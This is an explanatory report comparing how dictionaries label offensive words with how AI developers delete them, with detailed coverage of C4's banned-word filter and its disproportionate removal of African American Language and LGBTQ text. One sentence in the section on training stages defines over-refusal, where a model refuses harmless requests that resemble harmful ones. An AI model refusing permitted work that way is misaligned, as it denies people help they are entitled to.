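# Labeling versus deleting offensive language in AI training data and outputs

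## What it means to label, delete or block offensive language

Anyone who compiles a large collection of English text has to decide what to do with the offensive words in it. They can keep a word and label it, as dictionaries do when they define an ethnic slur and mark it "offensive" or "derogatory". Or they can remove the word, usually along with the sentence or page around it. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have more often removed words. Some delete text before a model learns from it, as the makers of the web collection C4 did using a list of banned words. Others block a finished system from showing certain words to its users.

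Dictionaries and AI developers treat offensive language differently partly because their purposes differ. A dictionary informs people, who then decide for themselves whether to use a word. A language model produces its own text, and Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that developers filter out abuse mainly so that the model will not write it. An alternative that keeps the text therefore also has to reduce the abuse the model produces.

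### The words and how people use them

A slur is a word that demeans people as members of a group. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, Stojnić and Lepore (2025) name race, religion, gender and sexual orientation among the usual grounds, and stress that membership alone is enough, even if the target has done nothing. People use an ordinary insult such as "moron" to find fault with one person. Profanity consists of crude words for things such as body parts and bodily functions, which Oxford's dictionaries mark "vulgar slang", according to the definitions that Nuccorini (2025) reproduces. Swearing at a flat tire demeans nobody, but a single list of banned words can include both profanity and slurs.

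Causing offense is also different from demeaning someone. Offense is a state of mind in a listener, but a slur shouted at a rally of bigots demeans its target even if nobody present minds, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out. Dictionaries distinguish the two with usage labels, which are notes on how people receive or mean a word, or one sense of it. Oxford's "offensive" describes the likely effect regardless of intention, while "disparaging", in Dictionary.com's guide *Disparaging, Offensive, Informal, Obsolete*, describes the intention regardless of effect. Other labels record age, such as "dated", which Oxford Languages' *Labelling our datasets* reserves for old-fashioned words that were current within the last hundred years. Some group names that were once neutral now offend, so their labels can go out of date.

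AI researchers seldom treat slurs as a separate category. They usually use the broader term toxicity, which covers rude, hateful or abusive text. The most influential definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that since 2017 has run Perspective API, a free online service for scoring comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also scores profanity, insults and identity attacks separately. Software like this is called a toxicity classifier. It learns to score text for toxicity by training on comments that people have rated.

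In practice, toxicity means whatever the chosen classifier scores as toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) shows that raters for Jigsaw's Perspective classifier worked from a looser rule than its public definition. They could label a comment toxic if it was rude or if it was likely to drive people away, and either was enough. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used Perspective to reduce harmful training data and to check what their models wrote. If the classifier wrongly scores some harmless way of talking as toxic, the filter removes it from the training text, and the model then scores better on the later test if it never writes that way. Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page gives December 31, 2026 as the service's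 last day, but a decade of research relies on its scores.

What an offensive word does in a sentence depends partly on whether the sentence uses the word or mentions it, a distinction from the philosophy of language. Using a word means applying it to someone or something, and mentioning it means talking about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that saying bananas have a peel uses the word, while saying "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Quotation counts as mention, and much necessary writing depends on it, including news reports, lessons, court filings, victims' testimony, and replies that repeat a hateful claim to refute it. People often leave out the quotation marks online, so a program cannot rely on punctuation to find mentions.

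On some accounts, a slur can do harm even when it is only mentioned. Stojnić and Lepore argue, using the invented slurs of the Harry Potter books, that a slur still offends inside quotation marks, even in a remark about how many letters it has. Moreno and Pérez-Navarro (2021), in *Beyond the Conversation*, hold that every occurrence helps to make the word seem normal, including a parent's warning to a child never to repeat it. They add that teaching can justify this effect. The argument is strongest for what a chatbot shows to the public and weaker for a training corpus, where hardly anyone will read the sentence.

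A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of communities' attitudes to such language, separates two forms. In pride reclamation, speakers present the word as an acceptable name for the group. "Queer" has largely been reclaimed this way, and a university can offer queer studies without demeaning anyone. In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie between members but remains unacceptable as a name for the group, and the same sentence from an outsider could be an attack. As *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) observes, one often has to know who is speaking to tell how the word is meant. Members of the group may also disagree about the word; older and younger members may see it differently, for instance.

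### How a language model learns, and where developers can step in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the several stages of making a language model. Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the internet, to create the pretraining corpus, the large text collection from which the model first learns. At this stage, they filter the text by deleting documents that contain a banned word or that a classifier scores too high. They could instead keep a document and add a tag or a reflection to it. A tag is a marker in the training text that identifies the kind of text the model is reading. A reflection is a short written judgment, inserted into a document, about the text before it.

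Pretraining follows and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which will continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers show the base model examples of good answers and reward the responses they prefer. They can also train it to refuse requests for abuse. If this training is too broad, the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

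Last, developers build the model into a product and may add filters that check what users type and what the model writes. Output blocking means stopping a deployed system from showing certain words or answers. It leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can still get the blocked content. Deleting text from the corpus, by contrast, changes what the model learns.

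How much deeper becomes clear from the exercise that makes up pretraining, next-token prediction. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, a word or part of one. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received a higher one. For a document of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

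L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token, given the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 1 in 100 adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one assigned 1 in 2 adds about 0.7.

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The council member called her neighbor a SLUR and resigned the next day", where SLUR stands for a real slur that is one token long. Training on this sentence raises the probability of the slur after the word "a", which trains the model to produce it. Two tokens later, the model has to predict "resigned". It will do better if it has learned that people can lose office for saying this word, so the sentence also trains it to understand the slur. Wang and colleagues write that next-token prediction "inherently entangles" the two abilities. Deleting the sentence removes the training for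 both. To train one without the other, the developer has to keep the sentence and change either its text or the training procedure.

A base model also imitates the text it was trained on. If its corpus contained many abusive threads, then given the opening of another, it will tend to continue it abusively, because that is the likely continuation. Filtering addresses this tendency directly by removing such threads from the corpus.

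### One slur in four sentences

Let SLUR again stand for a real slur, and GROUP for the people it targets. A corpus might contain all of these:

- An insult: "Go back where you came from, you SLUR."
- A news quotation: "In the recording, the council member calls her neighbor a 'SLUR'."
- A reclaimed use, from one member of GROUP to another: "Happy birthday to my favorite SLUR."
- A dictionary entry: "SLUR, noun, offensive: a member of GROUP."

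A word list, a toxicity classifier and a usage label would treat them differently.

| Sentence | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Usage label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Removed | High score, so probably removed | Kept, with SLUR marked "offensive" |
| News quotation | Removed | Depends on whether its training examples separated quotation from attack | Kept, with the same mark |
| Reclaimed use | Removed | Depends on the wording alone, since the score takes no account of the speaker | Kept, with the same mark unless the dictionary lists an in-group sense |
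| Dictionary entry | Removed | Uncertain: the slur is there, but nobody is under attack | Kept; the label is part of the entry |

A word list filter removes any text that contains a word from a fixed list of banned words. It takes little computation, and anyone can inspect the list and predict the outcome. All four sentences contain the string, so the filter removes them all. It keeps "People like you should not be allowed to live here" because no word in it is on the list. Words with two meanings also cause errors. *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors, includes one in which the speaker had a "queer feeling" of being watched, and a list that bans "queer" would remove it.

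A classifier gives each text a score, which for Perspective ranges from 0 to 1, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as toxic. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective's identity-attack score, though another team could reasonably choose a different one. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. No threshold helps with the birthday greeting because, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, Perspective scores a text without its sender, target or surrounding conversation. The greeting gets the same score whether it comes from a friend or a hostile stranger.

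Platforms are now replacing such classifiers with language models that apply a written policy, so the result depends heavily on how the policy is worded. According to Chance and Chang, the hate speech policy for Google's ShieldGemma lists racial slurs as a violation and permits positive references to a protected group. If SLUR is a racial slur, the birthday greeting fits both descriptions. Meta's Llama Guard 3 policy prohibits content that demeans or dehumanizes people for personal characteristics such as race, and the greeting does neither.

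The usage label removes nothing. It applies to a word or, as Merriam-Webster's *Usage Labels* explains, to a single sense of a word, which limits its usefulness for a corpus. "Offensive" applies equally to SLUR in all four sentences, so a human reader has to use context to tell which one is an attack. The label also doesn't show how harmful a slur is. Stojnić and Lepore complain that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines nearly every slur by naming the group and adding "offensive" or "derogatory", although slurs for the same group can differ widely in severity.

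Labels for training text would have to be more specific than a dictionary's, identifying each use of an offensive word as an attack, a quotation, a greeting between friends or a definition. A person or model has to make that judgment, which is no easier than deciding what to filter out. The advantage of labeling is that the sentence stays in the corpus even if the label is wrong. A wrong label can mislead the model, but a reviewer can correct it later, whereas a model trained on a filtered corpus never sees the deleted sentence.

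Deleting the news report and the dictionary entry removes harmless text that nobody meant to remove. The birthday greeting is harmless too, but losing it particularly affects GROUP. If a filter regularly removes such sentences, the model learns less about how the group's members talk to one another, while other people's small talk stays in the corpus. Deleting insults can also do harm, because a model trained on few of them may be worse at recognizing one. It would then be less useful to a moderator looking for abusive messages or a user asking why a remark was hurtful. These losses have to be weighed against any reduction in abuse the filter achieves. Keeping the text means labeling it and accepting the risk that the model will write the insult anyway.

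## How dictionaries record and label offensive words

Dictionary editors have kept and labeled offensive words for more than a century. They follow the descriptive principle, which means a dictionary records the words people actually use, with the meanings people give them, whether or not the editors approve. Dictionary.com's help page *Why Are There Offensive Or Explicit Words In The Dictionary?* adds that listing a word doesn't amount to recommending it. Oxford Languages' *Sensitivity Labelling* gives a more practical reason for keeping slurs: a reader who can't look one up may never find out that it offends.

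### From citation to label

A dictionary entry starts from citations, passages that show a word in use. Merriam-Webster collected 16 million of them on paper slips over more than a century. The passages come from newspapers and novels but also cereal boxes, seed catalogs and restaurant menus, according to Defector's *The Annotated History Of A Slur*, an extract from a 2025 book by a reporter who worked alongside the editors. Publishers now rely more on corpora, searchable text collections that can contain billions of words.

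An editor defining a word reads its citations and sorts them by meaning. A meaning that appears often enough, in enough publications and over enough years, becomes a sense with its own definition. If the citations show speakers insulting someone with that sense, or readers objecting to it, the editor adds a usage label. An entry may also include an example sentence, and some words need a usage note, a sentence or short paragraph on who uses the word and how others take it. *The Language of Ethnic Conflict in English Online Lexicography* (Pettini, 2023) quotes Oxford's note on "Gypsy", which explained that some people now consider the word derogatory or offensive and that many official bodies have switched to "Romani" or "Roma", but that "Gypsy" was still the most common name for the group among English speakers.

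How a dictionary labels a word depends on the evidence in its editors' files. For this reason, Merriam-Webster repeatedly changed how it labeled a slur for Native Americans that was the name of Washington's football team until 2020. The first Collegiate dictionary labeled the word "often contemptuous" in 1898, but the larger unabridged editions of 1909 and 1934 gave it no label. By then, according to Defector, the white writers whom the editors read treated the word as a harmless synonym for "American Indian", and the editors apparently did too. In 1945 someone filed a line from a Somerset Maugham novel that called the word "disrespectful". That citation may have been enough to justify the label "usually taken to be offensive" in the 1961 unabridged edition, but the smaller dictionaries that followed dropped the label again.

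The label came back after Native Americans complained. In 1977 Joyce Brunette, a reader in Washington, wrote to the editors that the word was racist and asked them to mark it as abusive. In 1980 Bert Samqua, an editor at the newspaper of the Seminole Tribe of Florida, wrote that they should explain that it was "usually taken to be offensive". The editors stamped Samqua's letter as used for the 1983 Collegiate, which has that label. Mother Jones' *"Often Contemptuous" and "Usually Offensive"* (2013) reports that the editors shortened the label to "usually offensive" in 2003. Their 2009 dictionary for learners advises readers to avoid the word.

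### Labels for intent and for effect

Dictionary.com labels a word's intent ("disparaging") separately from its effect ("offensive") because the two can differ. *Disparaging, Offensive, Informal, Obsolete*, the dictionary's guide to its labels, gives the example of "Eskimo". Many people who say it mean no insult, but many of the people they apply it to consider it racist, so the editors label it "Sometimes Offensive". When a word is both disparaging and offensive, the editors combine the labels, and for ethnic, racist and anti-LGBTQ slurs they use "Extremely Disparaging and Offensive".

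The same guide explains that "doofus" has no such label because the insult is already obvious from the definition. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a word is harmless. Anyone using dictionary labels as data would have to read the definitions too.

Editors don't always apply the labels "offensive" and "disparaging" evenly across groups. Pettini cites a 2003 study by Anita Henderson, who compared slurs for Black and white Americans in five dictionaries. Merriam-Webster's online Collegiate tended to label the words for Black people "offensive" and those for white people "disparaging". Perhaps the editors had evidence that white people minded the slurs less, but a reader can't tell from the labels alone.

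Oxford Languages' editors now review whole subject areas in what the publisher calls sensitivity reviews. Current reviews cover words for mental health and intellectual disability, political language, sex and gender, and race and ethnicity. Reviewers can change a definition, label, synonym, etymology, usage note or example sentence. Oxford then sends the revised data to the companies that license it, which can use the labels to filter what their users see. For example, a publisher of children's software can hide everything marked "vulgar slang" while a search engine shows it, so Oxford doesn't have to delete the words for either company.

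### Four disputes

The most famous quarrel over dictionary labels was mainly about correctness. Philip Gove, who edited *Webster's Third New International Dictionary* (1961), dropped most of the labels, such as "colloquial" and "erroneous", that the 1934 edition had attached to words its editors considered doubtful. According to The American Scholar, Gove marked "irregardless" as nonstandard but left "hep" and many other informal words unlabeled. The entry for "ain't" noted that many cultivated speakers used it. *The New York Times* called on the publisher to redo the dictionary, and *Life* accused it of abandoning good usage. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) considers the charges greatly exaggerated. Merriam did not withdraw the book, which sold well. Although Gove dropped most usage labels, his edition restored a warning to the slur for Native Americans.

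The next dispute was about the order of words in an entry. In 1997 Delphine Abraham, a computer technician in Michigan, looked up the best-known slur for Black people in Merriam-Webster's Collegiate. The definition began "a black person", followed later by a warning that the word was usually considered offensive. Abraham and a second campaigner, Kathryn Williams, wanted the entry to define the word first as a derogatory term, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Contents Under Pressure* (1997). On October 17 the NAACP, the civil rights organization, asked for a revision. Its president, Kweisi Mfume, objected to using Black people as the definition of a racist term, as the African American Registry reports.

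When threatened with a boycott, Merriam-Webster set up a committee of editors and outside consultants. In 1998 it adopted a new format for about 200 offensive words that put the warning before the definition. It refused to remove any of the words, JTA reported. Mfume was still dissatisfied. *IMPROPER NOUNS* (1998), a Washington Examiner column hostile to the campaign, quotes him as insisting that the word was "a racial slur, not a noun". Five years later a chain email announced that the NAACP had won. Despres (2003), a Merriam-Webster editor, replied on a linguists' mailing list that the Collegiate had labeled slurs for many years and had given this one a strongly worded usage paragraph since 1993. Despres wrote that the only real change in policy was moving the label from the end of the definition to the beginning.

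Moving the label did not answer Abraham's objection that if the slur meant "a black person", then the entry for "a black person" ought to give the slur. Despres replied that a definition explains what speakers mean by a word, not what anyone is. That is correct, but the old wording made it easy to miss because it defined the slur with a phrase that could replace it in a sentence. Pettini (2024), in *"View and Hide Definitions" of Racist Hate Speech*, found that 19 of the 121 slur entries in Google's English dictionary, which uses Oxford data, instead begin with wording such as "a contemptuous term for". This wording describes the word, so the definition mentions the slur and cannot be read as applying it to anyone.

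A 2019 petition objected to Oxford's treatment of the word "woman", including the insulting synonyms in its thesaurus. Oxford Languages replied that it would not exclude a widely used word solely because it was derogatory, and said it already labeled one of the synonyms, "bit", as derogatory. It also declined to make the entries for "man" and "woman" match, because people use the two words differently, but it promised to look for missing senses. Oxford revised the entries in November 2020. It changed one definition of "woman" from a man's wife or girlfriend to a person's, and said it had clearly labeled the offensive synonyms.

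Earlier in 2020, the *Oxford English Dictionary* drew criticism over a reclaimed slur. It had widened its entry for "yid", an offensive word for a Jewish person, to cover supporters and players of Tottenham Hotspur, a London football club with many Jewish fans, and had added an entry for "yiddo". Rival fans had shouted the words as abuse, and some Tottenham fans, Jewish and not, had adopted them as a name for themselves. The club called the definition misleading because it did not distinguish these contexts. The editors defended the entries as a record of usage and noted that they had labeled "yiddo" offensive and derogatory, but they accepted, as the club did, that a label was not enough, and promised to make the context clearer.

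### Where dictionaries delete

Publishers have sometimes set aside the descriptive principle for commercial reasons. In 1961, Gove had written an entry for the F-word, with a note that people considered it obscene. Gordon Gallan, Merriam's president and a former advertising manager, ordered the entry removed, predicting in a memo that it would seriously affect sales. The American Scholar reports that Gove called this the only direct interference from outside the editorial staff. The rival *American Heritage Dictionary* printed the word in 1969, and Merriam followed in 1973.

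Children's dictionaries have less room than adult ones, and their buyers are more anxious about offensive words. In 1977 and 1978, Merriam's editors discussed whether to drop a slur for Native Americans from a school dictionary. One editor, Mairé Weir Kay, wondered whether they could exclude it as a "smear word", and later wrote that it was "not a needed term". Defector, which quotes the editors' notes, reports that the 1983 Collegiate, a dictionary for adults, kept the word with a label.

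Word-game lists, unlike dictionaries, have no definitions to which an editor could attach a label, so the editor can only allow a word or ban it. In 2020 the North American Scrabble Players Association removed more than 200 slurs from the words its members may play. Developers who filter text with a word list limit themselves to the same two options.

After complaints in Brazil, Oxford Languages also reviewed the definition of "mulher-solteira" (literally "single woman") that Google users saw. Its editors concluded that the definition was correct for certain regions but misleading as displayed, so Oxford removed it from view. They judged the definition of "patroa", another word in the complaints, to be out of date and rewrote it.

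### How consistently dictionaries label slurs

Silvia Pettini, a linguist at Roma Tre University, has checked several online dictionaries against Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs. She looked up each English term on the list and noted whether the dictionary included it, whether it gave an ethnic meaning, and whether anything in the entry marked that meaning as offensive. *"Don't Use This Word"* (Pettini, 2023) covers the learners' dictionaries, which are written for people studying English.

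| Dictionary | Terms checked | Recorded | Marked as ethnic slurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's English dictionary | 285 | 188 | 121 |
| Oxford Dictionary of English on Lexico.com | 285 | 227 | 146 |
| Longman, for learners | 281 | 113 | 49 |
| Macmillan, for learners | 281 | 99 | 45 |
| Oxford, for learners | 281 | 115 | 48 |

Google's dictionary thus records 66% of the terms but treats only 42.5% as slurs. It doesn't record an ethnic meaning for most of the 164 terms that lack a warning. It omits 97 of them altogether and gives 37 only in an unrelated sense, such as "banana" for the fruit. The other 30 have an ethnic meaning but no warning. They include "Aussie" and "Kiwi", which few people would call slurs, and "Gypsy", for which Oxford's dictionary on Lexico.com had the note described above. The omitted terms are the more serious gap because they include several extremely offensive ones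 for Black, Arab and Native American people, and a reader who looks one up gets no warning.

When Google's dictionary labels a slur, the warning is prominent. Pettini found an "offensive" or "derogatory" label on 118 of the 121 entries, each with a warning triangle. In 25 cases, the definition stays hidden until the reader clicks "View definition". Longman's learners' dictionary goes further, ending about 70% of its definitions of slurs with "Do not use this word". Pettini counted warnings but did not test whether readers notice or obey them, so the figures can't show how much labels change what people say.

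Dictionary editors disagree about which terms to mark as slurs. The three learners' dictionaries each mark between 45 and 49 terms, but only 30 terms are on all three lists. Lexico.com and Google's dictionary are both built on Oxford data, yet Lexico.com marks 28 terms that Google's does not. Editors also disagree about severity. In *Labelling Food-Related Slang Terms for Nationalities in Learner's Dictionaries of English*, Moruzan compared six dictionaries and found that one describes "limey", for a British person, as "slightly insulting", while another labels it only "informal" and "old-fashioned". All six mark "frog", for a French person, as insulting or offensive, but only Longman includes a warning not to use it. The disagreement is also old. In 2002 the linguist Robert Wachal compared the treatment of 26 ethnic slurs in 25 dictionaries, some of them from the 18th century. According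 to Defector, the labels for the slur for Native Americans varied most, from no label to "taboo".

Some of this variation reflects differences in the dictionaries' size and readership. Some of it arises because lexicographers have no agreed test for when a word counts as offensive, as Moruzan notes, citing the lexicographer Sidney Landau. A developer who copied a single dictionary's labels would also copy its omissions and its editors' judgment.

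### The objection to printing slurs at all

In *Slurring Words* (2013), Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, a view known as prohibitionism. Members of the targeted group, or others with enough standing, have ruled the word out, and every occurrence breaks that rule whatever the sentence means. Anderson and Lepore point out that a slur can offend where an ordinary insult would not, including inside quotation marks and in sentences that deny what the bigot says. If the offense came from the word's meaning, they reason, quotation should remove it, since quoting a word only mentions it. On this view, a dictionary breaks the rule by printing a slur as a headword, even with a label next to it.

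Critics reply that prohibitionism gets the order of events wrong. People need a reason to prohibit one name for a group and not another, and the obvious reason is that speakers were already using the prohibited name to demean the group. A newly invented slur can also insult its target before anyone has banned it. If so, the prohibition explains at most part of the offense, and the way people use the word must explain the rest.

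The theory could also allow dictionaries to record slurs, because prohibitions can have exceptions. Anderson and Lepore already need one for reclaimed slurs, which members of the group use without breaking the rule. A society could make a similar exception for reference books, as it does for court records. There is a good case for doing so, since someone who looks up a slur has usually met it already and wants to know what it means. Pettini quotes the lexicographer A. E. Cloete, who argues that leaving racist words out would not end racist attitudes and would deprive editors of the chance to warn people.

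Gove went further in private notes, writing that a word can't offend unless the people who read or hear it choose to be offended. The American Scholar rightly calls this one-sided, since it leaves out the speaker. Practicing editors take a position between Gove and the prohibitionists. They print slurs, but Google's dictionary hides some of the definitions behind a click and gives no example sentence in 109 of its 121 slur entries. Whatever the editors' reasons, readers see the word fewer times than they would in an ordinary entry.

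### Citation files and training corpora

Because those examples are missing, a finished dictionary contains offensive words but very few sentences in which anyone uses them on another person. A web corpus is full of such sentences, because most people who write online are using words rather than defining them. A developer who cited dictionaries as a precedent for leaving abusive threads in a corpus would be comparing two very different kinds of text.

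Dictionary editors' citation files resemble AI training data more closely than the published dictionaries do. Merriam-Webster and Oxford Languages both collect evidence freely but are selective about what they publish. Merriam-Webster's citation slips record the casual racism of novelists, critics and reporters as it appeared in print, and the company kept the slips whether or not they led to a label. Oxford Languages draws its evidence from sources including specialist journals, newspapers and social media, but its editors revise or remove definitions and example sentences that repeat prejudiced statements.

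That arrangement works because an editor decides what goes from the files to the public. Editors can read a hundred insults to define a word without becoming inclined to write more. Pretraining has no equivalent step, because the model trained on the corpus also writes the answers. Citation files are therefore a good argument for keeping the evidence, but they don't show what a model will write after training on it.

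Editors also know more about each citation than developers usually know about a web page. A citation slip identifies its source, and colleagues add notes to the file about what the evidence shows. A page scraped from a forum may not reliably show who is speaking or to whom, which is the information needed to recognize a reclaimed slur. There are also far too many pages for people to read, so developers have to leave most of the judgments to software.

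For decades, Merriam-Webster's files held plenty of examples of the slur for Native Americans, but the editors left it unlabeled in several dictionaries because few of the examples came from the people it named. Letters from Native readers helped correct the mistake, which more text of the same kind would not have done. Those letters had to quote the word to object to it, and Brunette's also cited a slur for Jewish people as a comparison. A word list filter run over the files would have removed Brunette's letter along with the insults.

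## C4, a web corpus cleaned with a list of banned words

The word list that Google used to clean C4 began at Shutterstock, a stock photography company. Engineers compiled it to keep certain words out of the site's autocomplete suggestions and recommendations, according to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Their test for a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, so they made a best guess. A wrong guess did little harm because the list only affected what the site suggested.

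Shutterstock published the list for anyone to use or extend, and it now covers 28 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. The English version has more than 400 words, according to Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023). They include "porn", "sex" and "swastika", as well as a slur for gay men and the best-known slur for Black people, in a spelling that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The list doesn't categorize its words, so a program that uses it treats "sex" the same way as a slur.

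### One listed word removes the page

Google engineers built C4 in 2019 to train a language model called T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes the process, which started with one month's pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive run by a small nonprofit. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) explains that Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech so that researchers can study it. The archive leaves the cleaning to whoever trains a model.

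Most of the team's rules removed text that was not ordinary English prose, such as menus, error messages and computer code. Another rule removed every page containing a word on Shutterstock's list. The team grouped offensive language with placeholder text and code as content unlikely to help with the tasks they planned to test, such as translation, summarizing and answering questions. They did not present the rule as a way to stop T5 from writing abuse.

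C4's rules delete any line containing "Javascript", but they delete a whole page if it contains a word on the banned list. Suppose a county health department has a 60-sentence page about the HPV vaccine, with a banner asking visitors to enable Javascript and a sentence explaining that the virus usually spreads during sex. The Javascript rule would remove only the banner, but because "sex" is on the list, C4 would drop the entire page. It would also drop a court judgment that an employer had discriminated "because of sex", however many pages of legal reasoning surrounded the phrase.

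This rule is especially likely to remove long documents. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a listed word, independently of the others, a page of n tokens would survive with probability (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. That is about 96% for a page of 430 tokens but only 37% for a court judgment of 10,000. Listed words are not independent on real pages, because a page that contains one sexual term often contains more, but a longer page is still more likely to contain at least one.

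Orr interviewed one of C4's creators in 2022 about why the team used a ready-made list. None of the nine engineers on T5 was responsible for the dataset, and none felt able to define harmful content for everyone else. Google also would not have let them publish their own list. With a public list, they could keep their opinions out of the corpus and leave the choice of words to Shutterstock. The creator called it "the best bad option" and told Orr that the loss of text about marginalized groups was "somewhat expected but not intended".

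### What the list removed

Google's lawyers let the team release the code for building C4 but not the corpus, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus from the same crawl in three versions. One had only the English-language filter, one had every filter except the word list, and one had all the filters. The pages removed by the word list are those in the second version but not in the third.

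| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English filter only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 30 million documents, or 8% of those that had passed every other filter. They held 42 billion tokens, 21% of the text. Dodge and colleagues' figures imply that removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and retained ones about 430, as one would expect if longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

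To find out what these pages were about, the researchers took a random sample of 100,000 and had a program sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary, giving more weight to words that were frequent on a page and rare elsewhere. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

Dodge and colleagues also found clusters of hate speech in the other 69%, but they did not count the abusive documents, and they doubted that human readers would fully agree on which pages were inappropriate. A largely sexual cluster also contains some pages that aren't pornography. The study shows that the list removed a great deal of useful text, but not exactly what proportion of the removals were mistakes.

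The list also affected T5's vocabulary. Google chose the model's tokens from text that had already passed the filter, so the English tokens did not include the banned words. T5 therefore splits "sex" into two tokens, "s" and "ex".

### Sexual orientation and dialect

Dodge and colleagues next tested whether pages that mention particular groups were more likely to disappear. They searched for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI) for each:

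PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

PMI is zero if the list removes pages with the term at the average rate, and positive if it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientations, including "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "heterosexual", scored highest, above those for racial and ethnic groups. PMI measures how strongly a term is associated with removal, so it doesn't give the share of pages containing the term that the list removed.

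Pornography probably accounts for much of this link, since "lesbian" is a common label for it. When the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating. The phrase "same-sex marriage" alone may get a page removed if the program treats a hyphen as the end of a word. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but it shows that the list removed ordinary writing about gay people along with pornography.

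To study dialect, the researchers classified the language of each page and did not try to identify its author, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four categories: African American Language (AAL), Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English and "other". AAL is the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans. The researchers assigned each page to the category with the highest probability.

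| Category | Share of its pages removed by the list | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The filter was thus almost seven times as likely to remove a page in AAL as one in white-aligned English. Classification errors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, but the exact rates may be inaccurate. The model learned from tweets, and web pages are usually longer and more formal. Each page also counts fully toward its most probable category, whether that probability is 0.30 or 0.95. The result may also be partly circular. If the reclaimed slur on the list was common in the tweets that the model associated with AAL, a page containing it was more likely to be classified as AAL and was certain to be removed.

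Judging from the table, AAL would have made up only about 0.1% of C4 even without the list, so the list was not the main reason the corpus contains so little of it. Baack points to an earlier cause, which is that Common Crawl favors sites that many other sites link to and is therefore less likely to collect those of digitally marginalized communities. The list then removed nearly half of the AAL that remained. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any to measure the effect.

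### The case for the list, and what it misses

A public word list takes little compute to run and makes a corpus easier to audit. Dodge and colleagues could rebuild the removed text only because Google had published its rules and used a list that anyone could read.

Losing useful pages also mattered less in 2019 because the team had far more text than it needed. The main T5 experiments trained on about 34 billion of C4's 156 billion tokens. Raffel and colleagues found that T5 did better on every group of tasks when trained on C4 than on unfiltered text. Its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was 71.4 with the filters and 68.0 without. But they switched off nearly all the filters at once, so the gain may have come from removing menus and duplicates rather than from the word list.

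The list probably did reduce pornography. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a prompted language model to classify 3 million web pages. It labeled 4.1% of the pages from Common Crawl as toxic, more than half of them for sexual content, compared with 2.11% of those from C4. The paper attributes the difference to keyword filters, although C4's other rules may have contributed. The figure for FineWeb, a newer filtered version of Common Crawl, was 3.9%.

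Dodge and colleagues point out that the list misses innuendo and microaggressions, which are small everyday slights against members of a group. It also misses respelled words, such as a slur with an asterisk in place of a vowel. Their paper prints slurs this way, but the filter would still remove the paper because it gives "porn" and "sex" as examples of banned words.

Orr describes a *Washington Post* investigation that found text in C4 from white supremacist and anti-trans sites, as well as more than 72,000 instances of "swastika", even though the word is on the list. Orr does not explain why the filter didn't remove them. Shutterstock invites additions to the list, so someone may have added the word after Google built the corpus.

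These failures make the list a poor way to remove hate speech, however well it removes pornography. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists to filter web text.

### Which corpora kept the list

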